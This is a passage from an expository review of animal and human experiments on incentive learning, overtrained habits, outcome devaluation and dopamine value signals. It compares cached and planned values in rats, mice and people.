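Dickinson and colleagues checked this by varying whether the lever earned the salt. As *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes it in simplified form, one group of rats pressed a lever for salt water and got plain water from time to time without pressing. For the other group, the drinks were swapped. Both groups got the two drinks equally often. The experimenters then gave all the rats a salt appetite and tested them in extinction.

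Both groups pressed about equally often, so pressing did not depend on whether the lever had produced the salt water. Rats did press more when they were short of salt and when they had drunk more salt water during training. This is most likely a Pavlovian effect, because the rats had learned to associate the box itself with salt, which excited them when they were salt-starved, and pressing was an obvious thing for an excited rat to do there.

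In the two-action experiment by Lopez and colleagues, by contrast, incentive learning changed how often rats performed the particular action that had earned the revalued drink. So a new bodily need can make a cue attractive at once, and even increase activity around it, without raising the value a rat assigns to an action's outcome. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that in earlier experiments, rats experiencing their first salt appetite did not choose actions that would have obtained salt until they had tasted salt in that state.

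Rats' preferences for places can also change without relearning. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. When later tested with no drinks present, salt-starved rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. Reversing their states reversed their preferences. Going to a compartment is a kind of action, but the rats could have just been attracted by its sights and smells.

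Dopamine-blocking drugs provide separate evidence for two processes. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues found that one such drug stopped a reward cue from increasing rats' approach to the goal and their performance of an action. However, Dayan and Berridge report that incentive learning proceeds normally under a dopamine blocker.

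### The lever and the flap

How close an action is to the food also affects whether its value changes at once. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food and then push open a flap to reach it. Some rats were trained hungry and tested full, without ever having eaten the food when full. They pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap. Other rats were trained full and tested hungry, and they pressed slowly but opened the flap often. In both groups, lever pressing matched the rats' hunger during training, while flap opening matched their hunger during the test, so the rats treated the same food as having a different value at each step.

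The flap might have smelled of food, but a later experiment without a flap produced the same split between two actions that didn't differ in smell. Balleine and colleagues describe this 1995 experiment, in which rats performed one action and then another for pellets. When the rats were full, they did less of the second action but not of the first. They cut back on the first only if they had eaten the pellets while full.

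The same rule applies to illness. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press for sucrose in a single session, then gave them lithium chloride either immediately or after a delay too long to cause an aversion. Before the extinction test, half of each group tasted sucrose again and half drank water. *Two Kinds of Motivational State* describes the resulting four groups. Only the rats that had received lithium immediately and then tasted sucrose again pressed less. Illness alone did not reduce pressing because the rats still had to discover that sucrose now disgusted them.

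This fits the devaluation experiments described earlier. Adams and Dickinson's rats became ill on several occasions after eating the pellets, so they encountered the pellets again after the first illness. Rats that eat their fill of a food just before a test experience that food as they become full. Standard devaluation procedures therefore often include unplanned incentive learning.

A result that Robert Rescorla reported in the early 1990s seemed to contradict the rule. After a single illness, his rats cut back on the action that had earned the food paired with that illness, even though they had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that his boxes had no flap, which put the lever one step closer to the food. When they took the flap off their own boxes in 1995, lever pressing responded to changes in hunger at once. The missing flap plausibly explains Rescorla's result,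 though this explanation relies on comparing different laboratories.

Dayan and Berridge cite experiments that show a similar gradient for Pavlovian cues. A cue paired directly with food lost its effect as soon as the food was devalued, while a second cue, paired only with the first, was less affected.

Dickinson had an experience of his own that fits the pattern, which Byrnes retells. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and when he put some in his mouth, he gagged. The night's illness had already given him an aversion, but it did not affect his plans until he was nearly at the fruit. (An anecdote can't carry much weight, but it is useful to have one subject who could report what he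 was trying to get.)

Nearness and Pavlovian influence are hard to separate, because the sights and smells that predict food are strongest at the last step before it. Balleine and colleagues combine the two explanations. They think a Pavlovian process, which responds at once to a changed need, governs actions near the reward, while actions further away depend on the reward value the animal has experienced. Byrnes likewise attributes the immediate changes to inborn circuits that respond to bodily predictions, and says these predictions fade quickly with distance.

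### What the rats may have learned before the experiment

Byrnes raises the possibility that the salt-starved rats had occasionally been slightly short of salt while growing up and had eaten slightly salty food. If so, they might have learned that salt is good when they lack it and later applied this to the salt water. Their sudden attraction to the salt water would then have depended on earlier learning.

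The sugar-water experiments include a case of this kind. In 1996 Shipley and Colwill trained hungry rats to earn pellets with one action and an 8 percent sucrose solution with another. When tested thirsty, the rats favored the sucrose action even though they had never drunk sucrose while thirsty. Giving them that experience didn't strengthen the preference. Lopez and Paredes-Olay suggest that such weak sugar water tastes enough like plain water for rats to treat the two alike. Laboratory rats drink water when thirsty every day, so they would have finished their incentive learning long before the experiment. Byrnes reports that Dickinson and Balleine found the same immediate effect with dilute sugar water.

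There is also direct evidence that early experience affects the appetite for salt. *Aldosterone-elicited sodium appetite* reports that injections of aldosterone, one of the hormones that signal a salt shortage, made ordinary rats drink more salt water. Rats kept with salt water in their cages since birth did not do so until they had spent some time without it. The paper concludes that the appetite depends on learning. This fits poorly with the SSIB account, which takes rats' behavior the first time they are depleted of salt as evidence of an inborn link between the need and the taste.

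Generalization seems the less likely explanation for the salt-lever experiment, though, and Byrnes agrees. Rats seem to treat weak sugar water like water, but not stronger solutions. The salt-starved rats would have had to generalize from a trace of salt in their feed to a solution three times as strong as seawater, which had disgusted them more than 50 times. A good test would be to repeat the experiment with rats raised with unlimited salt from birth.

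Even if the rats had already learned the value of salt when short of it, a plain cached value for the lever would still give the wrong prediction, because they had never seen the lever in that state. Their earlier learning could have changed their response to the lever only if they expected salt to follow it.

### An old value inside a goal-directed action

The thirsty rats could still have been acting from habit. Dayan and Berridge describe how Daw and colleagues would explain their behavior. The planner can compute that sugar water is worth more to a thirsty rat, but its estimate is uncertain because the state is new. The cache has no information about the change, so its estimate stays as certain as before, and it takes control. Drinking sugar water when thirsty makes the planner's estimate more certain, and the planner regains control. On this theory, the planner's value was never out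 of date, even while the cache controlled behavior.

The small amount of training makes this less convincing. In Daw and colleagues' model, the cache gains control because long experience makes its values reliable. But the rats in the illness experiment had earned sucrose in only one session, and Lopez and colleagues' rats had only four sessions at the lever. After so little training, the cached values should be uncertain too. Daw and colleagues could reply that a new bodily state makes the planner's estimates even more uncertain, and these experiments measured neither uncertainty.

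*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* confirmed that full rats press less only if they have already eaten the pellets while full, but found that the size of this effect depended on how much training the rats had received. The earlier devaluation experiments showed that overtrained rats may keep pressing for food they have learned to reject.

Dayan and Berridge hypothesize another way a planner could act on an out-of-date value. Over long training, a rat's idea of the food it is working for might become less specific, changing from a particular pellet to something like "tasty food." An aversion to the pellet would then not affect this more general goal. The rat would look habitual in a devaluation test even though it was still pursuing an outcome.

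The most natural reading is that the moderately trained rats were goal-directed but mistaken about how much the goal was worth. They knew which action earned which drink, as the two-action experiments show, but they chose according to the value they had experienced each drink to have in a different bodily state. Dickinson's walk to the watermelon stalls is the clearest example, since he knew what he was looking for and was wrong only about how much he would like it.

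When a planner's estimate of an outcome's worth is out of date, the error affects every plan that leads to that outcome, whereas a stale cached value does not. A planner that overrates watermelon will overrate every route to a watermelon stall, including routes it has never taken, until it tastes watermelon once and the new estimate corrects all of those plans.

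## The search for overtrained habits in people

Adams found that long practice can make rats keep performing an action after its outcome has lost its appeal. Researchers have struggled to show the same in people, although people ought to be easier to test. An experimenter can tell a person that a reward has lost its value and ask whether the person still wants it, but can't do either with a rat.

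### Three days of pressing for snacks

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported the first such result in 2009, in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. They copied the rat procedure closely. People who had fasted for at least six hours lay in a brain scanner and viewed abstract images on a screen. One image meant that a certain button could earn M&Ms, and another meant that a different button could earn Fritos corn chips. People could press as often as they liked. The buttons delivered rewards on a 10-second interval schedule, the kind that favors habits in rats, and people ate the snacks they had earned after the scan.

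One group had two eight-minute sessions on a single day. The other had four sessions on each of three days. Each person then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute extinction test. The 16 people with one day of training cut their pressing more for the food they were full of than for the other food. The 15 people with three days of training did not. (The experimenters left out one unusual person from the longer-trained group, but the result held with that person included.)

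The two groups had pressed at similar rates at the end of training, and their ratings of the devalued food fell by similar amounts. In the three-day group, the posterior putamen's response to the start of each pressing period also grew with training. Researchers think the putamen, part of the human striatum, corresponds to the dorsolateral region that rats need for habits.

### Failures to repeat the result

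*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that nine years later this was still the only experiment in which longer training had produced a habit in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues had tried five times to produce one this way between 2011 and 2016, with a different reward or threat in most of the experiments.

| People | What they worked for | How the outcome lost its worth | Training compared | Did longer training reduce sensitivity to devaluation? |
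|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding shocks to the wrists | The experimenter disconnected one electrode | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No |
| 72 | Avoiding loud noises | The experimenter removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Not consistently |
| 43 | Coins worth points | Instructions said that some coins now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per signal | No |
| 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | People ate their fill of one food | 1 or 3 days | No |
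| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | People ate their fill of one food | 1 or 3 days | No |

In the noise experiment, people given 48 trials seemed less sensitive to devaluation than people given 4, but people given 96 did not. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* similarly reports that five times as much avoidance training within one session had no effect on a later habit test.

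The last two experiments in the table were close copies of the 2009 one, run independently in New York and Amsterdam. People with three days of training averaged about 8,600 presses in New York and 11,400 in Amsterdam, compared with about 1,900 and 2,100 for people with one day. If the extra practice had produced habits, it should have shrunk the difference between pressing for the two foods. In New York, the change in pressing rate favored the wanted food by 0.66 presses a second after one day of training and by 0.84 after three. In Amsterdam, the figures were 1.41 and 1.39.

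Small samples don't explain these failures. De Wit and colleagues calculated from the size of the original effect that 16 people in total should have been enough to detect it. They did see people press for food they were full of, but extra training did not make this more common.

The 2009 experimenters told people at the start that they didn't have to keep pressing if they wanted no more of a food. The one-day group took the test the same day, while the three-day group took it two days later. In New York and Amsterdam, the experimenters repeated the instruction every day. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this difference was minor. But the daily repetition could have kept their three-day groups goal-directed, or the original three-day group may have forgotten the instruction rather than formed a habit.

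The other obvious difference was the scanner. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*, suggested that it might promote habits because lying in a scanner can be stressful, its noise may use up attention needed for planning, and such an unusual place may become strongly linked to the response. The team, which included Tricomi and O'Doherty, therefore repeated the experiment in a scanner with 123 people, about four times the original number. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data. Training for three days instead of one still had no detectable effect on sensitivity to devaluation. The team also could not link changes in the putamen to how habitual each person's behavior was.

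All three of the original experimenters also took part in a project across several laboratories, which Pool, Gera and colleagues, in *Determining the effects of training duration*, published in 2022. Its preregistered analyses again found that people cut their pressing for the devalued food by similar amounts after short and long training. (The later experiments in which Molinero and colleagues reversed a contingency fit the same pattern.)

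Three days of practice may have been too short to produce habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254. *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes people who practiced sequences of movements for 30 days, until they could perform them automatically. But the researchers could not use the task to test whether people would keep performing the sequences after devaluation.

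### Habits within a day, or a reward people still wanted

Pool et al. and Gera et al. drew a different conclusion from their own null results. They scored each person on how much more pressing fell for the devalued food than for the other food, then used a statistical method to cluster people with similar scores. After either amount of training, most people were in a cluster that had barely adjusted. The average effect of devaluation came from a minority who had adjusted a lot.

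Both teams inferred that the task produces habits very quickly. If most people already have a habit after one day, two more days of training can't add many. Pool and colleagues also found that people who reported more of a certain kind of stress were less likely to adjust, and recommended the task for studying why some people form habits more readily than others.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps for later, since they didn't have to eat what they earned on the spot. Others may stop eating before they are full, because they feel watched or want to finish the session, or may press because they are bored. All of them would look habitual in the test. The earlier teams had checked that people liked the devalued food less on average, but a large drop in some people can lower the average even if others like the food as much as before.

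They also find it implausible that habits reach full strength after a single day. Habits save effort in a stable situation, but a brain that formed strong habits so quickly would often repeat actions that no longer suited its surroundings. Even if one day were enough to start a habit, three days should make it stronger, and a good test should detect the difference.

To test their explanation, they replaced the food with money. Students pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth the same amount toward a payment of up to €15. One group had two training blocks on one day, and the other had twelve blocks over three days. The experimenters then told the students that one of the two rewards would now reduce their earnings. This gave students no reason to stockpile that reward and left the other as attractive as before. The researchers excluded sixteen students who could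 not say which image went with which reward, leaving 107.

Longer training again failed to produce habits, but this time most people adjusted. The analysis placed 71 of the 107 students (66 percent) in the cluster that was more sensitive to devaluation. The share was 56 percent after one day of training (31 of 55) and 77 percent after three days (40 of 52). This rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that the task produces habits within a day, because further training should at least leave those habits in place. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that the students who trained longer knew the task better and found the announcement less confusing.

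The researchers had expected a single cluster of goal-directed people but found two. However, most of the 36 people in the less sensitive cluster had also cut back on the devalued reward. On average they adjusted about as much as the "sensitive" people in the earlier experiments.

The scoring method also misclassified some people. Suppose one student presses for gold three times a second before the announcement and once a second afterward, while another goes from one press every five seconds to none. If neither changes how often they press for diamonds, the first scores 2 and the second scores 0.2, even though the second has stopped pressing for gold. The researchers' own data included students whom the analysis had labeled insensitive even though they never pressed for the devalued reward during the test.

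The 66 percent figure is difficult to compare directly with the minorities in the earlier experiments, because the new experiment changed both the reward and the method of devaluing it, and had no comparison group that ate its fill of a snack. An explicit announcement may also encourage people to think about what they are doing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that other researchers have detected overtrained habits after giving explicit instructions, so instructions alone can't be the reason most of their students adjusted.

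Other work supports their suspicion about feeding people until they are full as a way to devalue food. One study they cite found more habit-like eating under stress after people ate their fill. When later experimenters made the food taste bad instead, both stressed and unstressed people rejected it. In another cited study, smokers kept responding to tobacco cues after smoking as much as they wanted. The smokers knew they would want cigarettes again later, so their behavior could easily have been goal-directed.

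### What the correlations leave unexplained

If failed devaluation caused the apparent habits, people who still liked the devalued reward should have changed their behavior least. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues measured this relationship using Spearman's ρ (rho), which shows how closely two rankings of the same people agree. It is 1 if the rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. They found a ρ of 0.32 in their own data and, when they reanalyzed the two earlier datasets, 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' and 0.28 in Gera and colleagues'.

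All three correlations are statistically significant and in the expected direction, but modest. Squaring ρ gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for.

| Data | ρ | Share of variation accounted for | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vázquez-Millán and colleagues | 0.32 | 10% | 90% |
| Pool and colleagues | 0.20 | 4% | 96% |
| Gera and colleagues | 0.28 | 8% | 92% |

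The true relationship could be stronger, because a few ratings and a short test are imprecise measures, and imprecision weakens a correlation. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. If half the variation in both measures were noise, a true correlation of 0.64 would appear as 0.32. Even then, the ratings would account for only 41 percent of the variation in behavior. The rest could include real habits as well as boredom, forgotten rules and differences in how vigorously people press.

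The ratings also suggest that devaluation rarely failed completely in the money experiment. People in the less sensitive cluster rated the devalued reward higher than the other cluster did, but still far below the reward that kept its value. Most of them had evidently registered the announcement, so their weaker response needs further explanation.

The correlations don't show that liking caused the pressing, either. A student who wasn't paying attention to the announcement might both rate gold highly and keep earning it. That would still be a failure of devaluation rather than a habit, but general carelessness could produce the same correlation. The researchers had not preregistered these analyses.

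In both snack datasets in the reanalysis, the change in people's pressing was related to how far their liking for the devalued food had fallen relative to the other food, but not to how far their hunger had fallen. An experimenter who only confirms that people are full could therefore miss those who would still enjoy another M&M.

The evidence favors Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' narrower claim that someone who keeps pressing in this task may well still want the reward. The claim that most people form habits in a day needs better evidence. But correlations of this size can't establish that everyone who kept pressing was goal-directed.

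### Responding before there is time to think

People could respond at their own pace in the main snack tests and in the test with diamonds and gold bars. Someone with a habit may feel an urge to press the old button, remember that the reward is now worthless, and stop in time, so a habit could exist without affecting the result. De Wit and colleagues tried to prevent this in two tests by hurrying people. They showed each image for one second in the coin experiment and for 0.8 seconds in an extra test in Amsterdam, but longer training still made no difference.

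In a 2019 experiment, Hardwick and colleagues controlled more precisely how much time people had to respond. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the experiment. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four images. One group practiced for 4,000 trials over four days, while another stopped once they knew the pairs, after about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the images, and everyone learned the new rule.

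In the test, people heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The image appeared at a varying time before that tone, so the experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare. The heavily practiced group pressed the old key more often than the other group when they had little time, but the difference disappeared when they had more than 600 milliseconds. The practiced people knew the new rule and could follow it, but the old response was ready first. The limits of 0.8 seconds and one second in the earlier tests may therefore have been too long to reveal a habit.

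Several laboratories have since confirmed that people make more of these errors when they have less time. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* also reports a reliable effect of overtraining, both in a maze task with several stages per trial and in a version with only the final stage.

Hardwick's test changed the correct key for an image but didn't devalue any reward. The errors therefore show that people can make a practiced response before newer knowledge corrects it, but not that they will work for something they no longer want.

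Other researchers have brought the two kinds of test closer together. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments by Luque and colleagues in which people had to switch to a different response when an outcome lost its value. People were slower to respond correctly for devalued outcomes than for outcomes that kept their value, and this delay grew with training, but only under time pressure. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, a 2026 report, found that people were slower and less accurate when switching away from overtrained responses after devaluation than when responding in training.

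The results are weaker when people only have to hold a response back. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same training but different tests. Over six days and 1,440 trials, people learned whether a character called Sam should phone or cycle to each of four organizations. Two organizations led to pictures of nature and two to pictures of faces, and every correct choice earned points.

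The experimenters then told 29 people that Sam was bored with one kind of picture, so responding to the organizations that led to it would lose points. For the other 28, two organizations now wanted the opposite form of contact. Both groups had to respond when a tone sounded, with 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare.

The researchers calculated a habit index for each test. In the devaluation test it was

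1 − (share of valued trials with a press − share of devalued trials with a press)

A person who responded only for the wanted picture would score 0, and one who responded equally often for both would score 1. The index for the other test compared correct responses where the rule was unchanged with old responses where it had reversed, so perfect adjustment again scored 0.

| Time to prepare | Habit index when the correct response reversed | Habit index when the outcome lost its worth |
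|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 seconds | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.5–0.8 seconds | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.8–1.1 seconds | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1.1–1.4 seconds | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Giving people more time removed most of their errors in the reversal test. In the devaluation test, more time lowered the index only slightly, mainly because people responded more often for the picture Sam still wanted. They correctly held back on about 83 percent of devalued trials even in the shortest window, and extra time did not significantly change that figure. People under time pressure therefore showed little sign of pressing for the unwanted picture out of habit.

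A likely reason is that a hurried person who does nothing gets a devalued trial right. When the correct response has been reversed, doing nothing is wrong, so the person must choose between the old response and the new one. Rafei and colleagues cite work by Du and Haith, who detected an effect of overtraining on withholding a response only when they used associations people had learned long before the experiment, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

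Some of the people who kept responding for the unwanted picture may not have had a habit either. Before the final test, the group's score on a quiz about which organization led to which picture had fallen from 93 to 79 percent. The experimenters then corrected people's mistakes, but those who had scored lower still tended to distinguish less between the valued and devalued outcomes in the test. Two people did the opposite of what the announcement called for. Rafei and colleagues didn't ask anyone how much they now wanted each picture, so they couldn't tell who had accepted the change.

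They also had no group with short training, so their reversal result confirms the effect of time pressure but can't show that six days of practice caused the errors. There were only two possible responses, so a person who guessed would also have produced the old one about half the time. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* that how habits and goals interact under time pressure remains unclear.

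### What to check before calling a value stale

A student who still hopes to take the M&Ms home has a good reason to press the M&M button. An observer who could read the value that the student's brain assigned to pressing would be wrong to call a high value stale, because the experimenter had failed to change the student's goal.

Averages can't settle this for a given person. After the devaluation and before the test, the experimenter has to ask each person how much they want each outcome and confirm that they know which action earns it. Offering a choice between the two outcomes would also help, because people may rate a food as they think the experimenter expects. The experimenter should then test the same person with and without time pressure.

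| Does the person still want the outcome? | With plenty of time | Under time pressure | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Keeps responding | Keeps responding | The person is pursuing the outcome |
| No | Stops | Keeps responding | An old tendency remains, and slower thought overrides it |
| No | Keeps responding | Keeps responding | A strong habit, if the person knows what the action earns |
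| No | Stops | Stops | No sign of a habit |

The second row needs a comparison with people who have had little practice, since anyone makes mistakes when rushed. The last row is weak evidence that no habit exists if people only have to withhold the old response, as the experiment with Sam showed. A test is more likely to reveal a habit if people must replace the old response with a new one.

Even a clear result in the second row would not show that the old tendency is a cached value, since a value-free link between an image and a key could produce the same hurried errors. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that measured people's reliance on model-based and model-free learning in one task and their sensitivity to devaluation in another. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but how much people relied on model-free learning made no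 difference. Persistence in these tests may therefore be better evidence of how well a person plans than of what values the person has stored.

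## Value signals recorded in the brain after an outcome changes worth

Behavior alone can't show whether a stored value is out of date, so researchers have recorded brain signals that seem to track value, changed what an outcome was worth, and checked whether the signals changed too.

Many of these experiments recorded dopamine, which behaves more like a TD prediction error than a stored value. The error at an unexpected cue mostly reflects the cue's learned value, while the error at the reward also reflects the reward's current worth. The dopamine response to a cue can therefore stay out of date after the response to the reward has changed.

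### Salt and its cues

The quickest change appeared in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. Tindell and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, recorded single cells in this region in rats that had learned one cue for sugar water and another for intensely salty water. The cells normally fired strongly to the sugar cue but not to the salt cue. The experimenters then made the rats short of salt for the first time and presented the cues without the tastes. The cells fired strongly to the salt cue the first time it appeared, before the rats had tasted salt while short of it. This matches the sudden attraction of Robinson and Berridge's rats to the salt lever.

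Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens while changing rats' need for salt. The dopamine response to salt itself changed with the need, even if the rats had never experienced salt in that state. A response to a cue for salt developed only after the rats had extensive experience with salt while they needed it. After that, the strength of the cue response depended on their current state.

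Other recordings also show that the response to the taste changes quickly. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, found that after rats lost sodium, the response of their midbrain dopamine cells to tasting salt went from below baseline to a large peak. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, recorded the opposite change as salt-starved rats received salt solution through a tube and gradually met their need. In the rats that met it, the dopamine response dropped sharply just before they stopped behaving as if they wanted the salt.

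### Hungry, thirsty and full

Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens during devaluation by satiety. Eight hungry rats pressed one lever for food pellets and another for sucrose solution, and liked the two rewards about equally. Before some sessions, the rats had an hour of free access to one reward, and they then chose the other more often.

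In those sessions, the first cue for each reward produced less dopamine than it had when the rats were hungry, but the drop was about the same for the reward they had just eaten and the one they still wanted. A difference appeared within the first fifth of the session, as the rats earned both rewards.

A few seconds after the first cue, however, the levers came out, and dopamine was already lower for the lever that earned the devalued reward. The rats had not yet received either reward in that session, though they had just spent an hour eating one of them and had experienced it while becoming full. The same electrode could therefore record the old ranking at the cue and the new one at the lever.

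The dopamine response to the rewards also contained a trace of an outdated prediction. Early in the session, the reward that had kept its value produced slightly more dopamine than on ordinary days, and this excess shrank with experience. A prediction error should follow this pattern if the reward is now worth more than the brain predicted. By the same reasoning, the devalued reward should have produced less dopamine, but the experimenters found no consistent drop.

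When the rats were next tested hungry, the cue for the previously devalued reward produced its usual response on the first presentation. A planner could do this, but so could a critic that stores a separate value for each bodily state. If the critic has learned that the pellet cue is worth 0.9 when the rat is hungry and 0.2 when it is full, it can use the 0.9 as soon as the rat is hungry again. An immediate change in a signal is therefore weak evidence of planning if the animal has been in the same state before.

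In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues trained 11 mice to respond to one tone for food and another for water. They then tested the mice after a night without food or a night without water, on alternating days. The figures are the dopamine cells' average peak responses, in standardized units.

| State | Response to the food tone | Response to the water tone |
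|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Thirsty | 4.4 | 8.4 |

The signal matched the current need, but the mice received food and water throughout the tests, so they could have learned what each tone was worth in each state. The experimenters also used a drug to activate hunger-promoting cells in mice that had eaten freely, which increased the dopamine response to the food tone but not to the water tone. A hunger signal is therefore enough to change the response, though the mice already knew what food was worth when they were hungry.

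Most of the individual dopamine cells responded to both tones, so a reading from one cell could show that something valuable was coming but not whether it was food or water.

### A cue that never came before a reward

A cue acquires a cached value only through experience of what followed it. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) tested whether dopamine cells respond to a cue that has never been followed by reward. Fourteen rats first heard sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, with no reward. They then learned that B brought a reward and D did not. Finally, they heard A and C again, without reward.

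A standard TD critic would give A no value, because B had no value to pass back when the two were paired, and A was not played later when B became valuable. Yet the rats went to the food cup more during A than during C. They could do this by combining "A leads to B" with "B brings food."

The experimenters recorded 52 likely dopamine cells in the final test, identifying them by their responses to B. These cells fired more in the first second of A than of C. Novelty can't explain the difference, because the rats had heard both sounds equally often. Cells whose responses to B and D differed more also tended to show a larger difference between A and C (correlation 0.63), so the same cells seem to signal both directly learned and inferred values. *The expanding role of dopamine* (Doll and Daw, 2016) described the result as part of growing evidence that these cells play a more sophisticated role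 in predicting reward than researchers had thought.

The result rules out a cache that learns only from direct experience, but it does not show that the rats worked out A's value when they heard it. A successor representation would have stored the prediction that B follows A and given A a value as soon as B became rewarding. Or replay between sessions could have raised A's cached value before the test. In either case, the cells could have responded to A without any planning at that moment.

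Dopamine cells can also help to change the value of a reward that is absent. In *Devaluing memories of reward*, Fry, Russell and colleagues taught mice that a sound came before sugar water. They then played the sound alone and made the mice ill. The mice later drank less sugar water, although drinking it had never been followed by illness. Switching off dopamine cells while the sound was paired with illness prevented this effect. After four times as much training with the sound and sugar water, pairing the sound with illness normally no longer produced the aversion, but stimulating dopamine cells restored the effect. A plain cached value can't explain the original effect, because the mice had to connect the illness with the particular reward that the sound brought to mind.

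### The two-step task and a mixed signal

In people, one brain signal may combine cached and planned values. The main evidence comes from the two-step task. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) reports brain scans of 17 people doing this task. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols. Symbol A leads to a pink pair of options 70 percent of the time and a blue pair 30 percent of the time. Symbol B does the reverse. The person then chooses an option from the pair and either wins money or doesn't. Each option's chance of winning drifts slowly, so the values of the pairs keep changing.

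Suppose all the options are worth 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. Someone chooses A, happens to get the blue pair, and wins. The winning blue option rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A model-free learner that credits the win directly to its first choice also raises A to 0.6, and leaves B at 0.5. A planner instead works out where each symbol is likely to lead:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

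value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

After this win, the model-free learner favors A and the planner favors B. The participants' choices showed both tendencies. A model that took a weighted average of model-free and model-based values fitted their choices best, with a typical weight of 61 percent on the model-free values.

| Source of the value | Symbol A | Symbol B |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.60 | 0.50 |
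| Model-based | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Weighted average (61% and 39%) | 0.57 | 0.53 |

A signal that carried the average would be 0.57 for A, which matches neither the cached value nor the planned one, and nobody could recover those two values from the average alone.

Activity in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based prediction errors, although the researchers had reason to expect a purely model-free signal because earlier scans had linked activity there to TD prediction errors. They calculated the errors a model-free learner would make on each trial and how far a planner's errors would differ. This difference explained activity in the left and right ventral striatum that the model-free errors did not. The model-based share of the signal also tended to be larger in people whose choices relied more on planning.

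A second analysis, of activity at the start of each trial, gave a less clear result. Activity depended on whether the same choice had won last time, as model-free learning predicts. If activity also reflected planning, the effect of a win should depend on whether the choice had led to its usual pair. This dependence was not significant across the group, but it was larger in people whose choices relied more on planning.

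The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which reflect input from the cortex and local activity as well as dopamine. The two kinds of value could therefore come from different cells in the same small area. Daw and colleagues also suggest that a planner's predictions may help train the system that selects actions, which could later choose the same actions without planning. If so, the training signal would contain planned values even when the resulting choices looked automatic.

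### A currency that became worthless

Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, taught 41 people which symbols went with three fictional currencies and, separately, which buttons earned them. A fourth symbol went with no currency. In a test that hid their earnings, people pressed more for a currency when they saw its symbol. After some retraining, the experimenters announced that one currency was now worthless and repeated the test.

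With the neutral symbol on the screen, people went from pressing about ten times in eight seconds for that currency to pressing about once, and the currency's own symbol no longer significantly increased their pressing.

Responses to the devalued currency's symbol fell relative to responses to the neutral symbol in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, the putamen and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that often tracks value. The researchers had predicted, in a plan reviewed before they collected the data, that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex would become more active as people held back an automatic response. The participants had not received the devalued currency since the announcement, which suggests that the news alone changed the signals.

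The scans support this less firmly than the behavior does. The largest change between the tests was in the response to the neutral symbol, whose meaning had stayed the same. In the putamen and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, responses to the currency symbols did not differ significantly from the response to the neutral one in either test alone. The putamen's relative response also fell for a currency that had kept its worth. People whose behavior changed more did not show larger changes in brain activity. Participants also had little practice with the buttons, so the experiment can't show what these signals would look like during an overtrained habit.

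### Why the recordings disagree

| Study | Signal | What changed | Experience of the outcome after the change | Response to the cue or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tindell and colleagues | Cells in the ventral pallidum | First salt shortage | None | New worth at once |
| Cone and colleagues | Dopamine in the accumbens | Need for salt | Extensive experience required | New worth only after learning |
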